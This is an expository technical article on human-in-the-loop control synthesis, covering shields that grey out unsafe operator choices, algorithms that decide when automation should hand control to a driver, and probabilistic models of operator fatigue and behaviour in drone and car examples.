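# Human-in-the-loop control synthesis: restricting an operator's choices and explaining the restrictions

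## How a shield limits what an operator can choose

Human-in-the-loop control synthesis automatically constructs control software for systems in which a person makes some of the decisions. Engineers specify in a formal language what the system must do and must never do, and an algorithm turns that specification into a component that works alongside the person. For example, an operator might fly a drone by picking waypoints on a map. At each move, several waypoints are available, while others are greyed out and cannot be clicked. If the drone is in restricted airspace and has to leave on its next move, every waypoint inside the zone is grey.

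A display like this raises the questions of which choices the software should block and what the operator should learn about the blocked ones. Computer scientists have a fairly complete mathematical answer to the first question, but the second is less settled. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* closes with a list of open problems, including whether anyone can explain such restrictions in ways that increase people's trust.

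### Synthesis, checking and shields

A controller chooses a system's next action based on sensor readings. Controller synthesis computes a controller directly from the rules the system must follow. In model checking, the more familiar method, engineers design the controller first, and a program then searches its possible behaviours for one that breaks a rule.

Verification and full synthesis are both hard to apply to large systems. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues pointed out in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) that a complex design may have too many behaviours to check, while full synthesis needs a complete description of what the controller should do, which can be as hard to write as the controller is to build. They proposed leaving the controller unchanged and computing a separate component, called a shield, that enforces, while the system runs, only the few rules that must hold with certainty.

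Their example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may take into account car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never switches from one road to the other without a red phase in between.

Like that controller, a human operator cannot be verified in advance. People who plan drone missions get tired, carry heavy workloads and do not always know exactly how the autopilot will execute a command.

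### Rules that a shield can enforce

Shields mostly enforce safety properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a tank holding less than one litre. A violation can be detected at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Deadlines are also safety properties. If a drone must arrive within 30 minutes, it has failed as soon as 30 minutes have passed without its arrival.

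A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a drone reaching its destination. Delay alone never violates this property, because the drone may still arrive later, so a shield has no clear point at which to step in. It can at best keep the good outcome possible, for instance by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way.

Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "if". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use it for the inflow valve of a hot-water tank. One of their rules is:

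G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

G means "at every moment" and X means "one step from now", with steps of one second. The rule requires that, at every moment, if the valve is closed now and open in one second, it must also be open in two seconds and in three. Once opened, the valve therefore stays open for at least three seconds, which limits wear.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for a tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve, once opened, cannot close again for three seconds. In that time, up to two litres a second may flow in, possibly with nothing flowing out, so the level could rise by six litres. Even with only one valve, an operator who saw "open" greyed out at 94 litres would have to work through this arithmetic to understand why.

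### The game behind the grey waypoints

To find limits of this kind, researchers treat the problem as a safety game between the system, which picks the actions, and the environment, which is everything the system does not control, such as wind, other aircraft or a failing battery. The two take turns forever, and the system wins if no rule is ever broken. The environment has no intentions, but treating it as an opponent covers the worst case, much as a cyclist might ride as though any parked car's door could open.

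The winning region is the set of states from which the system can obey the rules whatever the environment does. A car heading for a cliff is in the winning region as long as its brakes can still stop it before the edge. Position alone does not determine whether a car is safe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe when parked but lethal at speed. An algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards from the forbidden states. The shield then leaves a choice open if it keeps the system inside the region however the environment responds, and greys it out otherwise.

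Outside the region, the environment has a counterstrategy, a plan that forces a violation whatever the system does, like a forced mate in chess. A counterstrategy can help explain why a choice is blocked, since it contains the chain of events that makes the choice dangerous.

A drone that had to allow for every other aircraft trying to ram it might never find a safe move. When planning for the worst case is this restrictive, the usual alternative is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to next states with known probabilities. For example, a drone sent north on a windy day usually goes north but occasionally drifts north-east. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced probabilistic shields for MDPs. Such a shield blocks an action only if the chance of a later violation would exceed a risk threshold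 even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards.

The threshold affects which choices the shield leaves open. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstration in which a learning program steered a simulated delivery drone past buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind would push it off course. With a threshold of zero over the next 20 steps, the drone had to fly all the way around the buildings. At 3% and 5%, it could fly between them, slightly further from the walls than it flew without a shield.

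A low threshold can still allow a high overall risk, because it applies to each decision separately. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) proved in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that if every permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the chance of a violation within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the system starts safe and never runs out of permitted actions. For a threshold of 1% and 100 steps, this bound is 63%. The actual chance may be far lower, but the shield alone does not guarantee that.

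### In front of the operator or behind

A corrective shield, or post-shield, acts after a decision, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, acts before the decision and offers only the safe actions. The traffic-light shield is corrective, while the one that produces the grey waypoints is preemptive.

The shield's placement hardly affects the computation. Cano and colleagues show that both kinds of shield come from the same solution of the game, a table of the actions permitted in every situation. But the placement changes the experience of whoever is deciding. Alshiekh and colleagues see an advantage in the corrective version because a learning program "does not even need to know that it is shielded". For a person, this looks more like a defect. The drone would fly to a waypoint that nobody had picked, and the operator would keep planning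 as if it had gone where they sent it.

Researchers from the same circle first applied shields to human operators in 2017. They moved the shield so that it blocks unsafe options before the operator chooses. The rules still hold, and the operator makes the final choice among the safe options. Because operators may want to know why a waypoint is greyed out, the researchers added a method that traces a blocked choice to the few rules responsible for it, and tried it on a simulated drone mission.

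### Sound, and no stricter than necessary

A shield is sound if it keeps the system from ever breaking the rules, whatever the operator picks from the list and whatever the environment does. It must also always leave at least one choice open. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, but it doesn't make a shield useful. A traffic light that always shows red to everyone satisfies all three rules above, but it never lets any traffic through.

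The second requirement is minimal interference, which means the shield blocks or changes an action only when that action would make it impossible to guarantee the rules. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines this precisely, using the set of all situations in which a shield would interfere with a given decision-maker. The best shield is the one whose set is contained in that of every other correct shield, for every decision-maker. At most one preemptive shield can meet that standard. With such a shield, careful operators will still see grey waypoints, but none that they wanted to choose.

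*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield as intervening if and only if a violation will surely follow. A shield computed from a game is stricter than that suggests, because it must guarantee safety and so blocks any action that the environment could turn into a violation. In one state of the water-tank game, it blocks closing the valve, although the level might well hold steady for a second and no harm result. An experienced operator may therefore find an option greyed out even though it has caused no harm every time before, and may reasonably suspect a software fault.

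### From circuits to people and learning programs

*Follow the STARs* traces shielding to two older lines of work: runtime monitoring, in which one program watches another as it runs, and supervisory control, an engineering theory in which a high-level controller may disable some actions of the controllers below it. Earlier enforcement methods stopped a program when it broke a rule, or delayed its actions until they proved harmless. A circuit can neither halt nor wait, because it must produce an output at every clock tick, so in 2015 Bloem and colleagues developed a corrective shield, which immediately replaces an illegal output with a legal one.

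The extension to operators came two years later. In the same year, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and may try something disastrous while learning. That branch grew quickly from 2018, first in computer games and later in robotics and driving. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) now applies the idea to large AI models. These programs do not need the restrictions explained to them, which may be part of why explaining shields has received less attention than computing them.

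### What the guarantee rests on

A shield's guarantee is a mathematical proof that rests on assumptions. The first is that the model of the environment, however crude, includes everything that can really happen. Alshiekh and colleagues build their game so that any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the system, so the shield guarantees nothing once the world departs from the model. If the water tank's inflow were three litres a second instead of the modelled two, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank would have taken in enough to reach 102.

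The second assumption is that the rules are the right ones. A shield whose only rule forbids collisions keeps the drone from hitting buildings but does nothing about noise over a hospital. Cano and colleagues note that designers of ordinary shields have to add speed and acceleration to the model by hand before they can write rules about them. Rules can also be too strict. If no choice satisfies all of them, no shield exists, and the practical remedy is to relax the rules.

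The sensor readings are probably the weakest of the three in practice. A shield designed to keep a system out of any state marked "collision" can still fail if the camera doesn't recognise the obstacle. Scarbro and colleagues worked on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Their perception software reports a set of possible positions, which contains the true one with a probability that the designer chooses, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate from labelled data how often the perception software errs and allow for a margin around each estimate. Their guarantee is conditional on the true error rates lying within those margins. The fully sound version is too slow on their largest test model.

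Readings can be late as well as wrong. Cano Córdoba computed shields based on the worst that could have happened since the last reading arrived, and tested them in a driving simulator.

The more states the shield has to allow for, the fewer actions are safe in all of them, so the operator has fewer choices. Some shields of this family can reach what Scarbro and colleagues call a stuck state, in which no permitted action is left. Every waypoint on an operator's map would then be grey. Scarbro and colleagues expect the automation to abort or revert to manual control at that point, where the system allows it.

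## Deciding when the automation should hand control to the operator

If the operator gets control back only when no permitted action is left, they have no time to prepare. The game used to compute a shield can provide an earlier warning, because it shows whether a failure is possible and how many steps away it is.

Handing over becomes necessary when a specification is unrealizable, meaning that no controller can satisfy it against everything the environment model allows. The model may be too pessimistic, or the system may lack something it needs, such as a sensor with enough range. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) gives an algorithm that computes a counterstrategy and proposes assumptions about the environment that would rule it out, which an engineer can add to the specification. Real traffic may still break these assumptions. *Synthesis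 for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) therefore has the automation drive while the assumptions hold and alert the driver when one fails.

### Three components and four criteria

Li and colleagues' design consists of an automatic controller, a human operator and an advisory controller, which determines when the operator should take over. The advisory controller sends a single signal, auto, which is true while the automatic controller can drive and turns false when the operator should take over. The operator can also step in unprompted by touching the wheel or pressing a pedal, and the operator's commands then replace the automation's. Li and colleagues consider it unsafe for the automation to override a driver.

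They took their requirements from a 2013 policy statement by the US road safety regulator. It describes cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and leave the driver a "sufficiently comfortable transition time" when those conditions end. Li and colleagues derived four criteria from this:

- Monitoring: the decision to alert the operator depends only on what has happened so far, including the environment's latest move, and never on a prediction.
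- Minimally intervening: the alerts minimise a cost that combines the likelihood of a failure with the burden of having the operator drive.
- Prescient: an alert comes at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the operator's response time and may differ between drivers.
- Conditionally correct: the automatic controller keeps all the rules while auto is true, and for another T − 1 steps after it turns false.

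Under the last criterion, the method guarantees nothing once the operator has taken over or the T − 1 steps have run out.

### From a counterstrategy to an alert

The algorithm first attempts ordinary synthesis. If that succeeds, the system needs no operator. If it fails, a counterstrategy exists, and the algorithm represents it as a graph. Each node is a situation in the game, and each edge combines a hostile move by the environment with a legal reply by the system.

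This graph contains two kinds of failure. At a dead end, the environment moves and the system has no legal response, so it violates a safety property. On a cycle, the environment can keep the system looping forever without the required event happening, which violates a liveness property. The algorithm contracts each cycle, along with any others that overlap it, into a single node. The resulting graph has no cycles, and all its paths end in failure.

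Next, the algorithm removes the failure nodes and every node from which a failure is at most T − 1 steps away. An alert inside this zone would come too late, so it has to come on some edge before the zone. To choose among the candidates, the algorithm gives each edge a weight:

weight = penalty × distance to failure ÷ number of moves open to the environment

The distance is the number of steps on the shortest path to a failure. A longer distance raises the weight because an operator who takes over early has to drive for longer. More possible moves by the environment lower the weight because a particular hostile move is then less likely. The engineer sets the penalty so that these weights stay below 1, the weight of an edge leading straight into a failure. With a penalty of 0.1, for instance, an alert on an edge that starts four steps from failure, where the environment has two possible moves,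 has a weight of 0.2. An alert on an edge that starts two steps from failure, with four possible moves, has a lower weight of 0.05.

The algorithm then computes a minimum cut, the cheapest set of edges whose removal leaves no path from the starting states to the danger zone. It is like closing the fewest and least important roads that will isolate a town. Each edge in the cut becomes an assumption of the form

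G(a → ¬X b)

where a describes the situation at the start of the edge and b the environment's next move. In words, the environment never follows a with b. With these assumptions added, the algorithm synthesizes the automatic controller again, this time successfully. The advisory controller needs no memory. It compares the current situation and the environment's next move with the list, and sets auto to false if they match an entry. Every edge in the cut starts at least T steps from failure, so the alert comes in time.

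The cut can produce new assumptions that are incompatible with the old ones, as it does in the small example that Li and colleagues use to illustrate the algorithm. The example has an input x, which can be pictured as mains power, and an output y, which can be pictured as a machine. The machine can run only when the power is on, and it must run again and again. The original assumption is that the power keeps going off, and the environment wins by leaving it off for good. The cut yields the assumption that the power will never be off at the next step. No environment can satisfy both assumptions, so a controller that never started the machine would meet the new specification. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) identifies a related weakness in specifications of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", which leave the system free to stop doing anything useful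 after one assumption is violated.

### Following a car with one step's warning

Li and colleagues' main example is an automated car, A, that has to follow car B while car C drives nearby. They divide a two-lane road into numbered cells, with even numbers in one lane and odd in the other. Car A starts in cell 4, with B directly ahead in cell 6 and C behind in the other lane, in cell 1. Cars A and C can advance up to two cells per step, and B only one. Car A sees two cells ahead unless another car blocks its view. The rules forbid collisions and require that, if A sees B now, it also sees B after the next step.

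No controller can guarantee this. Suppose B moves to cell 8, A follows to cell 6, and C advances to cell 5, beside A. If B then moves to cell 10 and C cuts into cell 8, C blocks A's path and view. Car A cannot escape into the other lane through cell 7, because another rule stops adjacent cars from crossing each other's paths. Car C can force a failure in one step whenever it is in cell 5 with B in cell 8 and A in cell 4 or 6.

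With T = 1, the algorithm produces three assumptions, all about the starting position. The first is

G((A = 4 ∧ B = 6 ∧ C = 1) → ¬X(B = 8 ∧ C = 5))

The second and third exclude the cases where B stays in cell 6 while C advances to cell 3 or cell 5. If any excluded case occurs, the driver gets an alert.

In all three cases, car C has only moved up in the other lane. It would need to make at least one more awkward move for A to lose sight of B, and most drivers in that position would probably keep going past. The guarantee therefore requires alerts during ordinary overtaking.

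The example also does not allow a longer warning. The method assumes that every starting state is at least T steps from the nearest failure node. Here, one move by the other cars can lead from the start to a position where C can force a failure, so the assumption is already false at T = 2.

It is also not obvious why handing over control should help. In the formal model, the operator receives the same inputs as the automatic controller and chooses from the same outputs, so a counterstrategy that defeats the controller also defeats the operator. The case for handing over depends on advantages outside the model. For example, a driver may see B through C's windows, or decide that following B no longer matters. These advantages are plausible, but the proof does not cover them, and Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on specifications rather than on drivers.

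### Is the environment really hostile?

To set the weights, Li and colleagues assume that the environment is equally likely to pick any move its counterstrategy allows, which makes a sudden swerve as likely as staying in lane. They chose this for simplicity and note that other probabilities would work. Wrong probabilities can put alerts in the wrong places, so that the operator has to respond more often than necessary. They do not make alerts late, because the T-step margin depends only on the shape of the graph.

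*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes comparing the environment's actual moves with the counterstrategy as a promising idea. The comparison shows whether the environment is behaving like an adversary, and the system can carry on if it is not. The 2014 advisory controller uses this idea only crudely, since a single matching move triggers an alert regardless of what came before.

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) uses more of the history. In one example, a vacuum robot must keep visiting every room, provided every door keeps opening. Classical synthesis has to allow for doors that shut whenever the robot approaches. The adaptive method prepares a strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, estimates from observation which ones do, and shifts towards the matching strategy. In tests this took up to a few hundred steps, which is acceptable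 for a cleaning robot but far too slow for a car being overtaken. Another alternative to calling a person is to repair the controller after an assumption fails, as *INPROVF* (2025) does for robots with the help of large language models.

### Choosing T

Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds for drivers. Dividing the reaction time by the length of a step and rounding up gives T. With half-second steps, T is between 2 and 5. In the car-following example, T = 1 would be enough for the slowest-reacting drivers only if a step lasted at least 2.5 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers about 69 metres in that time, so the cells would have to be very long.

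Those figures describe reactions to events on the road, and drivers who have been watching a film may need much longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, including a meta-analysis in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Means in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times also have a long right tail, so a value of T based on the average leaves a substantial minority of drivers with too little time.

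As the review defines it, takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, so it excludes the time needed to complete the manoeuvre. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, measured how much extra time helps. They asked 57 people in a driving simulator to take over and steer around a crash that was always seven seconds ahead at the time of the request. Nobody crashed, but denser traffic led to harder braking and made drivers feel less safe. Results were best when drivers had five to six seconds left after taking control. The researchers propose giving each driver their predicted takeover time plus 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and plus 5.30 seconds otherwise. The resulting times were 13% closer to what drivers said they wanted than a fixed seven seconds was. However, this comparison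 uses data from the same experiment as the rule, and no participant experienced the adaptive timing.

The choice of figure makes a large difference to T:

| Time to allow for | T with 0.5 s steps | T with 1 s steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reaction (1 s) | 2 | 1 |
| Slow reaction (2.5 s) | 5 | 3 |
| Mean takeover time (2.72 s) | 6 | 3 |
| Mean takeover time plus 6.35 s | 19 | 10 |
| Longest study mean (19.79 s) | 40 | 20 |

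Setting T to the largest plausible value also causes problems. The danger zone grows with T and may include the starting states, as it does in the car-following example. Alerts also come while the danger is still remote. The review by Liang and colleagues reports that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and that outcomes first improve as the available time increases and then slowly worsen. The prescient and minimally intervening criteria therefore conflict, and a single fixed T imposes the same compromise on every driver and every road.

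Even with a well-chosen T, the designer must decide what counts as a response. In the 2014 design, the operator is in control as soon as a sensor detects hands on the wheel. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that the first control input is an incomplete measure of readiness. A driver's attention to the road, understanding of the scene and ability to control the car develop at different speeds, and a driver who says "I'm ready" may only be complying with a request. Feng concludes that the vehicle must stay safe for as long as it waits for an answer, which could be longer than any preset number of steps.

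Data from real roads also suggest that the danger does not end when the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The study cannot show whether the automation would have done better, since drivers tend to step in when a situation is already getting worse. But the results suggest that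 a margin that ends at takeover is too short.

A monitor could instead consider a range of possible responses. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) predict future states, allowing for uncertainty about the human, compute how far those predictions satisfy or violate the safety rules, and adapt the control actions accordingly. This approach does not meet the 2014 monitoring criterion, which excludes predictions, and its results depend on the accuracy of the predictive model.

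### Handing control back

Li and colleagues suggest that the advisory controller keep watching after a takeover and signal the driver when the system reaches a state from which the automatic controller can again follow the rules, provided the mined assumptions hold. They leave the details of returning control to the automation to future work. If car C keeps moving up and dropping back, this scheme could pass control back and forth every few seconds.

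Adding a cost for each switch discourages frequent switching. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, decide when to switch control in either direction by comparing the expected future costs of human and automatic control. They also account for the probability that the operator will step in without being asked. An unprompted takeover is worthwhile only if the expected saving is at least the operator's switching cost divided by this probability. If the operator's switching cost is 2 units and the probability is 0.8, the saving must be at least 2.5 units. Control returns to the automation only when the expected cost of automatic control is lower by at least the sum of both sides' switching costs, which is 3 units if the automation's switching cost is 1. Between these two thresholds, whoever has control keeps it.

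When the task was to hold a quadrotor drone at a set altitude, this policy had a lower cost than leaving either the human or the automation in charge throughout. But Banik and Hovakimyan have not calibrated the probability against real operators. Their method also minimises an average cost, so unlike the 2014 algorithm, it does not guarantee that any rule will hold.

### Putting a price on attention

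The 2014 algorithm assumes that an operator is ready after T steps. In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) treat readiness as something the system must request and may not get, and they penalize requests. They combine three Markov models, which represent the system under automatic control, the system under human control, and the operator's attention. Control can pass to the operator only in certain states of attention.

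In the first example, a robot arm puts one small and one large object into a box. The arm succeeds in 85% of attempts on small objects and 50% on large ones when it works on its own, and in 95% and 75% when an operator steers it remotely. The operator is either attentive or inattentive. A request makes an inattentive operator attentive with a probability of 85% per step. Each step carries a penalty of 10 units if the operator is attentive at the end of it and 5 otherwise.

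The same calculation determines when to request the operator's attention and when to hand control back to the arm. If only speed matters, the best policy requests attention immediately and has the operator handle everything from then on. If only effort matters, it never requests attention, and the arm keeps trying until both objects are in the box. With a weight of 0.8 on success and 0.2 on effort, the operator still handles the large object. When only the small one is left, the operator gets one attempt while the system already signals that attention can drop. If that attempt fails and the operator's attention has lapsed, the arm takes over.

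Each of these policies is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Someone has to choose among them by setting the weights, and so decide how much of an operator's attention a faster or more reliable result is worth.

Response time in this model is random. With an 85% chance of being ready at each step, most operators are ready after one request, 15% need more than one and about 0.3% need more than three. The 85% is illustrative, but the distribution has a long right tail, as measured takeover times do. This realism means giving up the guarantee. Fu and Topcu instead maximise the probability of completing the task, with a discount for delay, so a policy may accept some risk of failure to spare the operator.

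Their second example is a mobile robot on a five-by-five grid. On pavement, the robot reaches the intended cell 95% of the time whether or not a person is driving. On sand, it does so 65% of the time under automatic control and 80% under human control, so the operator's attention is worth using only on sand. The 2014 algorithm cannot make this distinction because it has no measure of how much better the operator would do.

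Fu and Topcu take all these success rates as given, and acknowledge that engineers might have to learn them from experiments. They also keep the rates constant, so in their model an operator who has steered the arm for eight hours still succeeds with 75% of the large objects.

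## Modelling the operator's behaviour and errors

Synthesis algorithms can use many simplifying assumptions about the operator, such as that the operator never tires. The most cautious approach is to assume nothing and treat every action available to the operator as possible, much as a safety game treats the environment. The guarantee then holds for a novice, an expert and someone who has fallen asleep at the controls. A preemptive shield computed from a safety game provides this guarantee easily, because every choice it leaves open is safe.

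Assuming that the operator may do anything causes problems when the operator's choices also affect whether the job gets done. Such an operator could send a drone in circles all day, so no flight plan is guaranteed to finish. The alternative is a probabilistic model, which gives the likelihood of each choice and each error. An engineer can use it to predict how long a mission will take on average, but the prediction holds only for operators who choose and err at those rates. Even a probabilistic shield contains an optimistic model of this kind, since it assumes the safest possible behaviour after each action, which a tired operator may not manage.

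Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, stress that provable guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. A model probably differs most from reality when it describes a person. Engineers can model a machine because they designed it. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, write that models of people are considerably harder to build, partly because performance depends on states such as workload and vigilance that nobody can measure directly.

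An ordinary MDP has only one decision-maker, so if the operator's choices are left open, the algorithm will make them too, always choosing the ones that suit its plan. The engineer therefore has to either attach probabilities to those choices or make the operator a second player.

### A drone operator who gets tired

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) did both for the same job. A drone watches a road network with six waypoints, w1 to w6, and nine points along the roads between them, r1 to r9. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. The drone flies itself and picks most of its route, while the operator steers the camera. At three checkpoints (waypoints w2, w5 and w6), the operator also picks which road the drone takes next.

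The operator model is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP with no choices left in it, so that every step has a fixed probability. Each camera task works as follows:

1. A counter k, which records how many camera tasks the operator has done since the mission began, goes up by one. It stops at a fatigue threshold K.
2. The operator's workload is low or high, with a probability of 50% each.
3. The image is good with probability p_l(k) if the workload is low and p_h(k) if it is high.
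4. After a bad image, the drone loiters and the operator tries again. After a good one, the drone flies on, and at a checkpoint the operator picks each road with a fixed probability.

Fatigue enters through the accuracy functions:

p_l(k) = p_l(0) if k < K, and f × p_l(0) if k ≥ K

The function p_h(k) has the same form. The starting values p_l(0) and p_h(0) are higher for more proficient operators, and f is a discount for fatigue. In many of their experiments, Feng and colleagues set the starting values to 0.9 and 0.8 and the discount to 0.7, which gives these figures:

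| Operator | Good image, low workload | Good image, high workload | Average | Attempts per good image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested (k < K) | 90% | 80% | 85% | 1.18 |
| Tired (k ≥ K) | 63% | 56% | 59.5% | 1.68 |

The sudden drop in the model is a rough version of the decline psychologists find in vigilance tasks. In one study that Feng and colleagues cite, response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial value. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own numbers are fictional because they had no data from real operators.

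Workload is the weakest part of the model. In the model, workload changes at random regardless of what the operator does, and accuracy is never worse when workload is low. Wang and Pinto note that workload has no commonly accepted definition, and they cite evidence that too little of it also harms performance. The model therefore can't represent an operator who becomes less accurate out of boredom.

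The drone has its own MDP with 63 states: the six waypoints, eight angles of approach to each and the nine road points. Feng and colleagues combine the two models into a product, in which each state records both the drone's location and the operator's condition. The two models change state together whenever the drone loiters or flies on. The product has about 60,000 states, and PRISM, the software they used, can handle up to ten billion. The algorithm then finds the choices for the drone that minimise the expected time or fuel.

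### How the operator changes the flight plan

Two operators can need different plans for the same mission. Suppose the drone starts at w1, has to cover w1, w2 and w6, and uses one unit of fuel for each hop between neighbouring points. A cautious operator always avoids the restricted zones, and so leaves w2 by r5 and w6 by r2. The best plan for this operator visits w6 first, comes back through w1 and ends at w2, which uses 8 units of fuel. For an operator who leaves w2 by r7 and w6 by r3, the best plan visits w2 first and reaches w6 through a restricted zone, which uses 5 units.

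Fatigue makes less difference. By the figures in the table, a tired operator needs half an attempt more per good image. Each loiter takes 10 time units, so this adds about 5 per visit to a waypoint, whereas a detour of a single hop adds 60. This fits the results of Feng and colleagues, who varied the parameters and plotted the best available combinations of mission time and visits to restricted zones. The curves moved least with fatigue, more with accuracy and most with the operator's choice of roads. Anyone collecting data on real operators for a mission like this should probably start with the routes operators choose.

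The same curves show an operator how much time avoiding restricted zones adds. With the accuracies above for a rested operator, the three-waypoint mission takes about 400 time units if the drone may enter restricted zones, with an expected 0.75 visits to them. Avoiding the zones entirely takes at least 1,040 time units.

### An operator who may pick any road

In their second model, Feng and colleagues treat the operator as an opposing player who picks the roads at checkpoints and the angles at waypoints without any fixed probabilities. They want a plan that still works when an operator redirects the drone for unforeseen reasons, though they don't believe that operators are hostile. But an opposing player could also send the drone round w2, w6 and w5 forever. To rule this out, they add a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. Engineers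 could measure it in training, and unlike the probabilities of particular roads, it doesn't depend on the map.

If the operator never delegates, the expected time for the three-waypoint mission is around 3,500 time units. This is a worst-case figure because it allows for an operator who picks the least helpful road at every checkpoint. Few people do that, so a crew would almost always be back sooner.

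Feng and colleagues also describe a compromise, the admissible operating region, which is a set of probability distributions that must include the one describing the operator's choices. At a checkpoint with three roads, for example, an engineer might assume that the operator takes the first between 50% and 80% of the time. A region containing a single distribution gives the Markov chain again, and one containing all distributions gives the unrestricted opponent. A larger region covers more operators but gives weaker guarantees. The researchers suggest starting with a large region, finding the part that hurts the mission most, and collecting data on whether real operators ever behave that way.

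Engineers can also put intervals on probabilities such as the accuracy of a camera task. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that models with separate intervals are easier to solve than models in which one unknown affects many states. However, separate intervals, unlike a single unknown f, would allow an operator to be exhausted at w2, fresh at w5 and exhausted again at w6.

Uncertainty about the operator's priorities can lengthen the list of acceptable actions, whereas uncertainty about how the operator will behave tends to shrink the list of safe ones. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021) replace exact weights for goals such as speed and safety with intervals, and compute a controller that may allow several actions in the same state. In their tests, wider intervals led to more permitted actions.

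### The operator who never moves on

In the Markov chain, endless loitering has probability zero. Even a tired operator takes ten bad images in a row only about once in 8,400 visits. In a game that leaves the decision to the operator, the mission could go on forever, because a perfectionist could keep asking for another pass.

*Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by assuming that the operator is fair. A fair operator who faces the same decision infinitely often takes every available option infinitely often. The perfectionist may make the drone loiter many times but will, with probability 1, eventually let it go.

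The method applies to games that end with probability 1 against every fair operator, whatever the drone does. Castro and colleagues proved that a game meets this condition if it ends with probability 1 against an operator who picks every option with equal probability, again whatever the drone does. Only that operator needs to be checked, and an algorithm can do this in polynomial time.

Fairness also changes how the algorithm computes the drone's expected score. Suppose the operator can either loiter again, which earns nothing, or release the drone for the rest of the mission, which is worth 5 points. The operator plays the opponent and minimises the score, so the value v of this situation satisfies

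v = min(v, 5)

Every number up to 5 solves the equation. A value of 0 corresponds to loitering forever, which a fair operator never does, so the correct answer is the largest solution, 5. The algorithm therefore starts from an upper bound and works downwards. The bound is the best value the drone can achieve against a fixed fair operator, such as the random one.

Castro and colleagues tested this on a version of the drone mission in which the drone earns points for each new waypoint it photographs. They gave the drone a 30% chance of breaking down on any ordinary road and the operator a 50% chance of delegating at a checkpoint. The algorithm found the best circuit for each of three sets of rewards, and the order of the waypoints was different each time.

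However, fairness sets no time limit, so a fair operator can loiter until the battery is flat. A shield that protects the battery must still eventually block further loitering. A shield that enforces only safety properties doesn't need the fairness assumption, since loitering forever does not in itself break a safety rule.

### Learning a driver's habits

An algorithm can also build the operator model. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, did this for a driver who follows another car on a single-lane road. Their data came from a simulated driver and not from people. They wrote it in ACT-R, a framework for programs that imitate human perception, memory and decision-making in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. The simulated driver watches the headway h, which is the gap to the car in front divided by its own speed, and changes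 its acceleration a according to

Δa = c₁ Δh + c₂ (h − h*) Δt

Here h* is the headway the driver wants, Δt is the length of a time step, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first term responds to the gap opening or closing, and the second moves the car towards the preferred gap.

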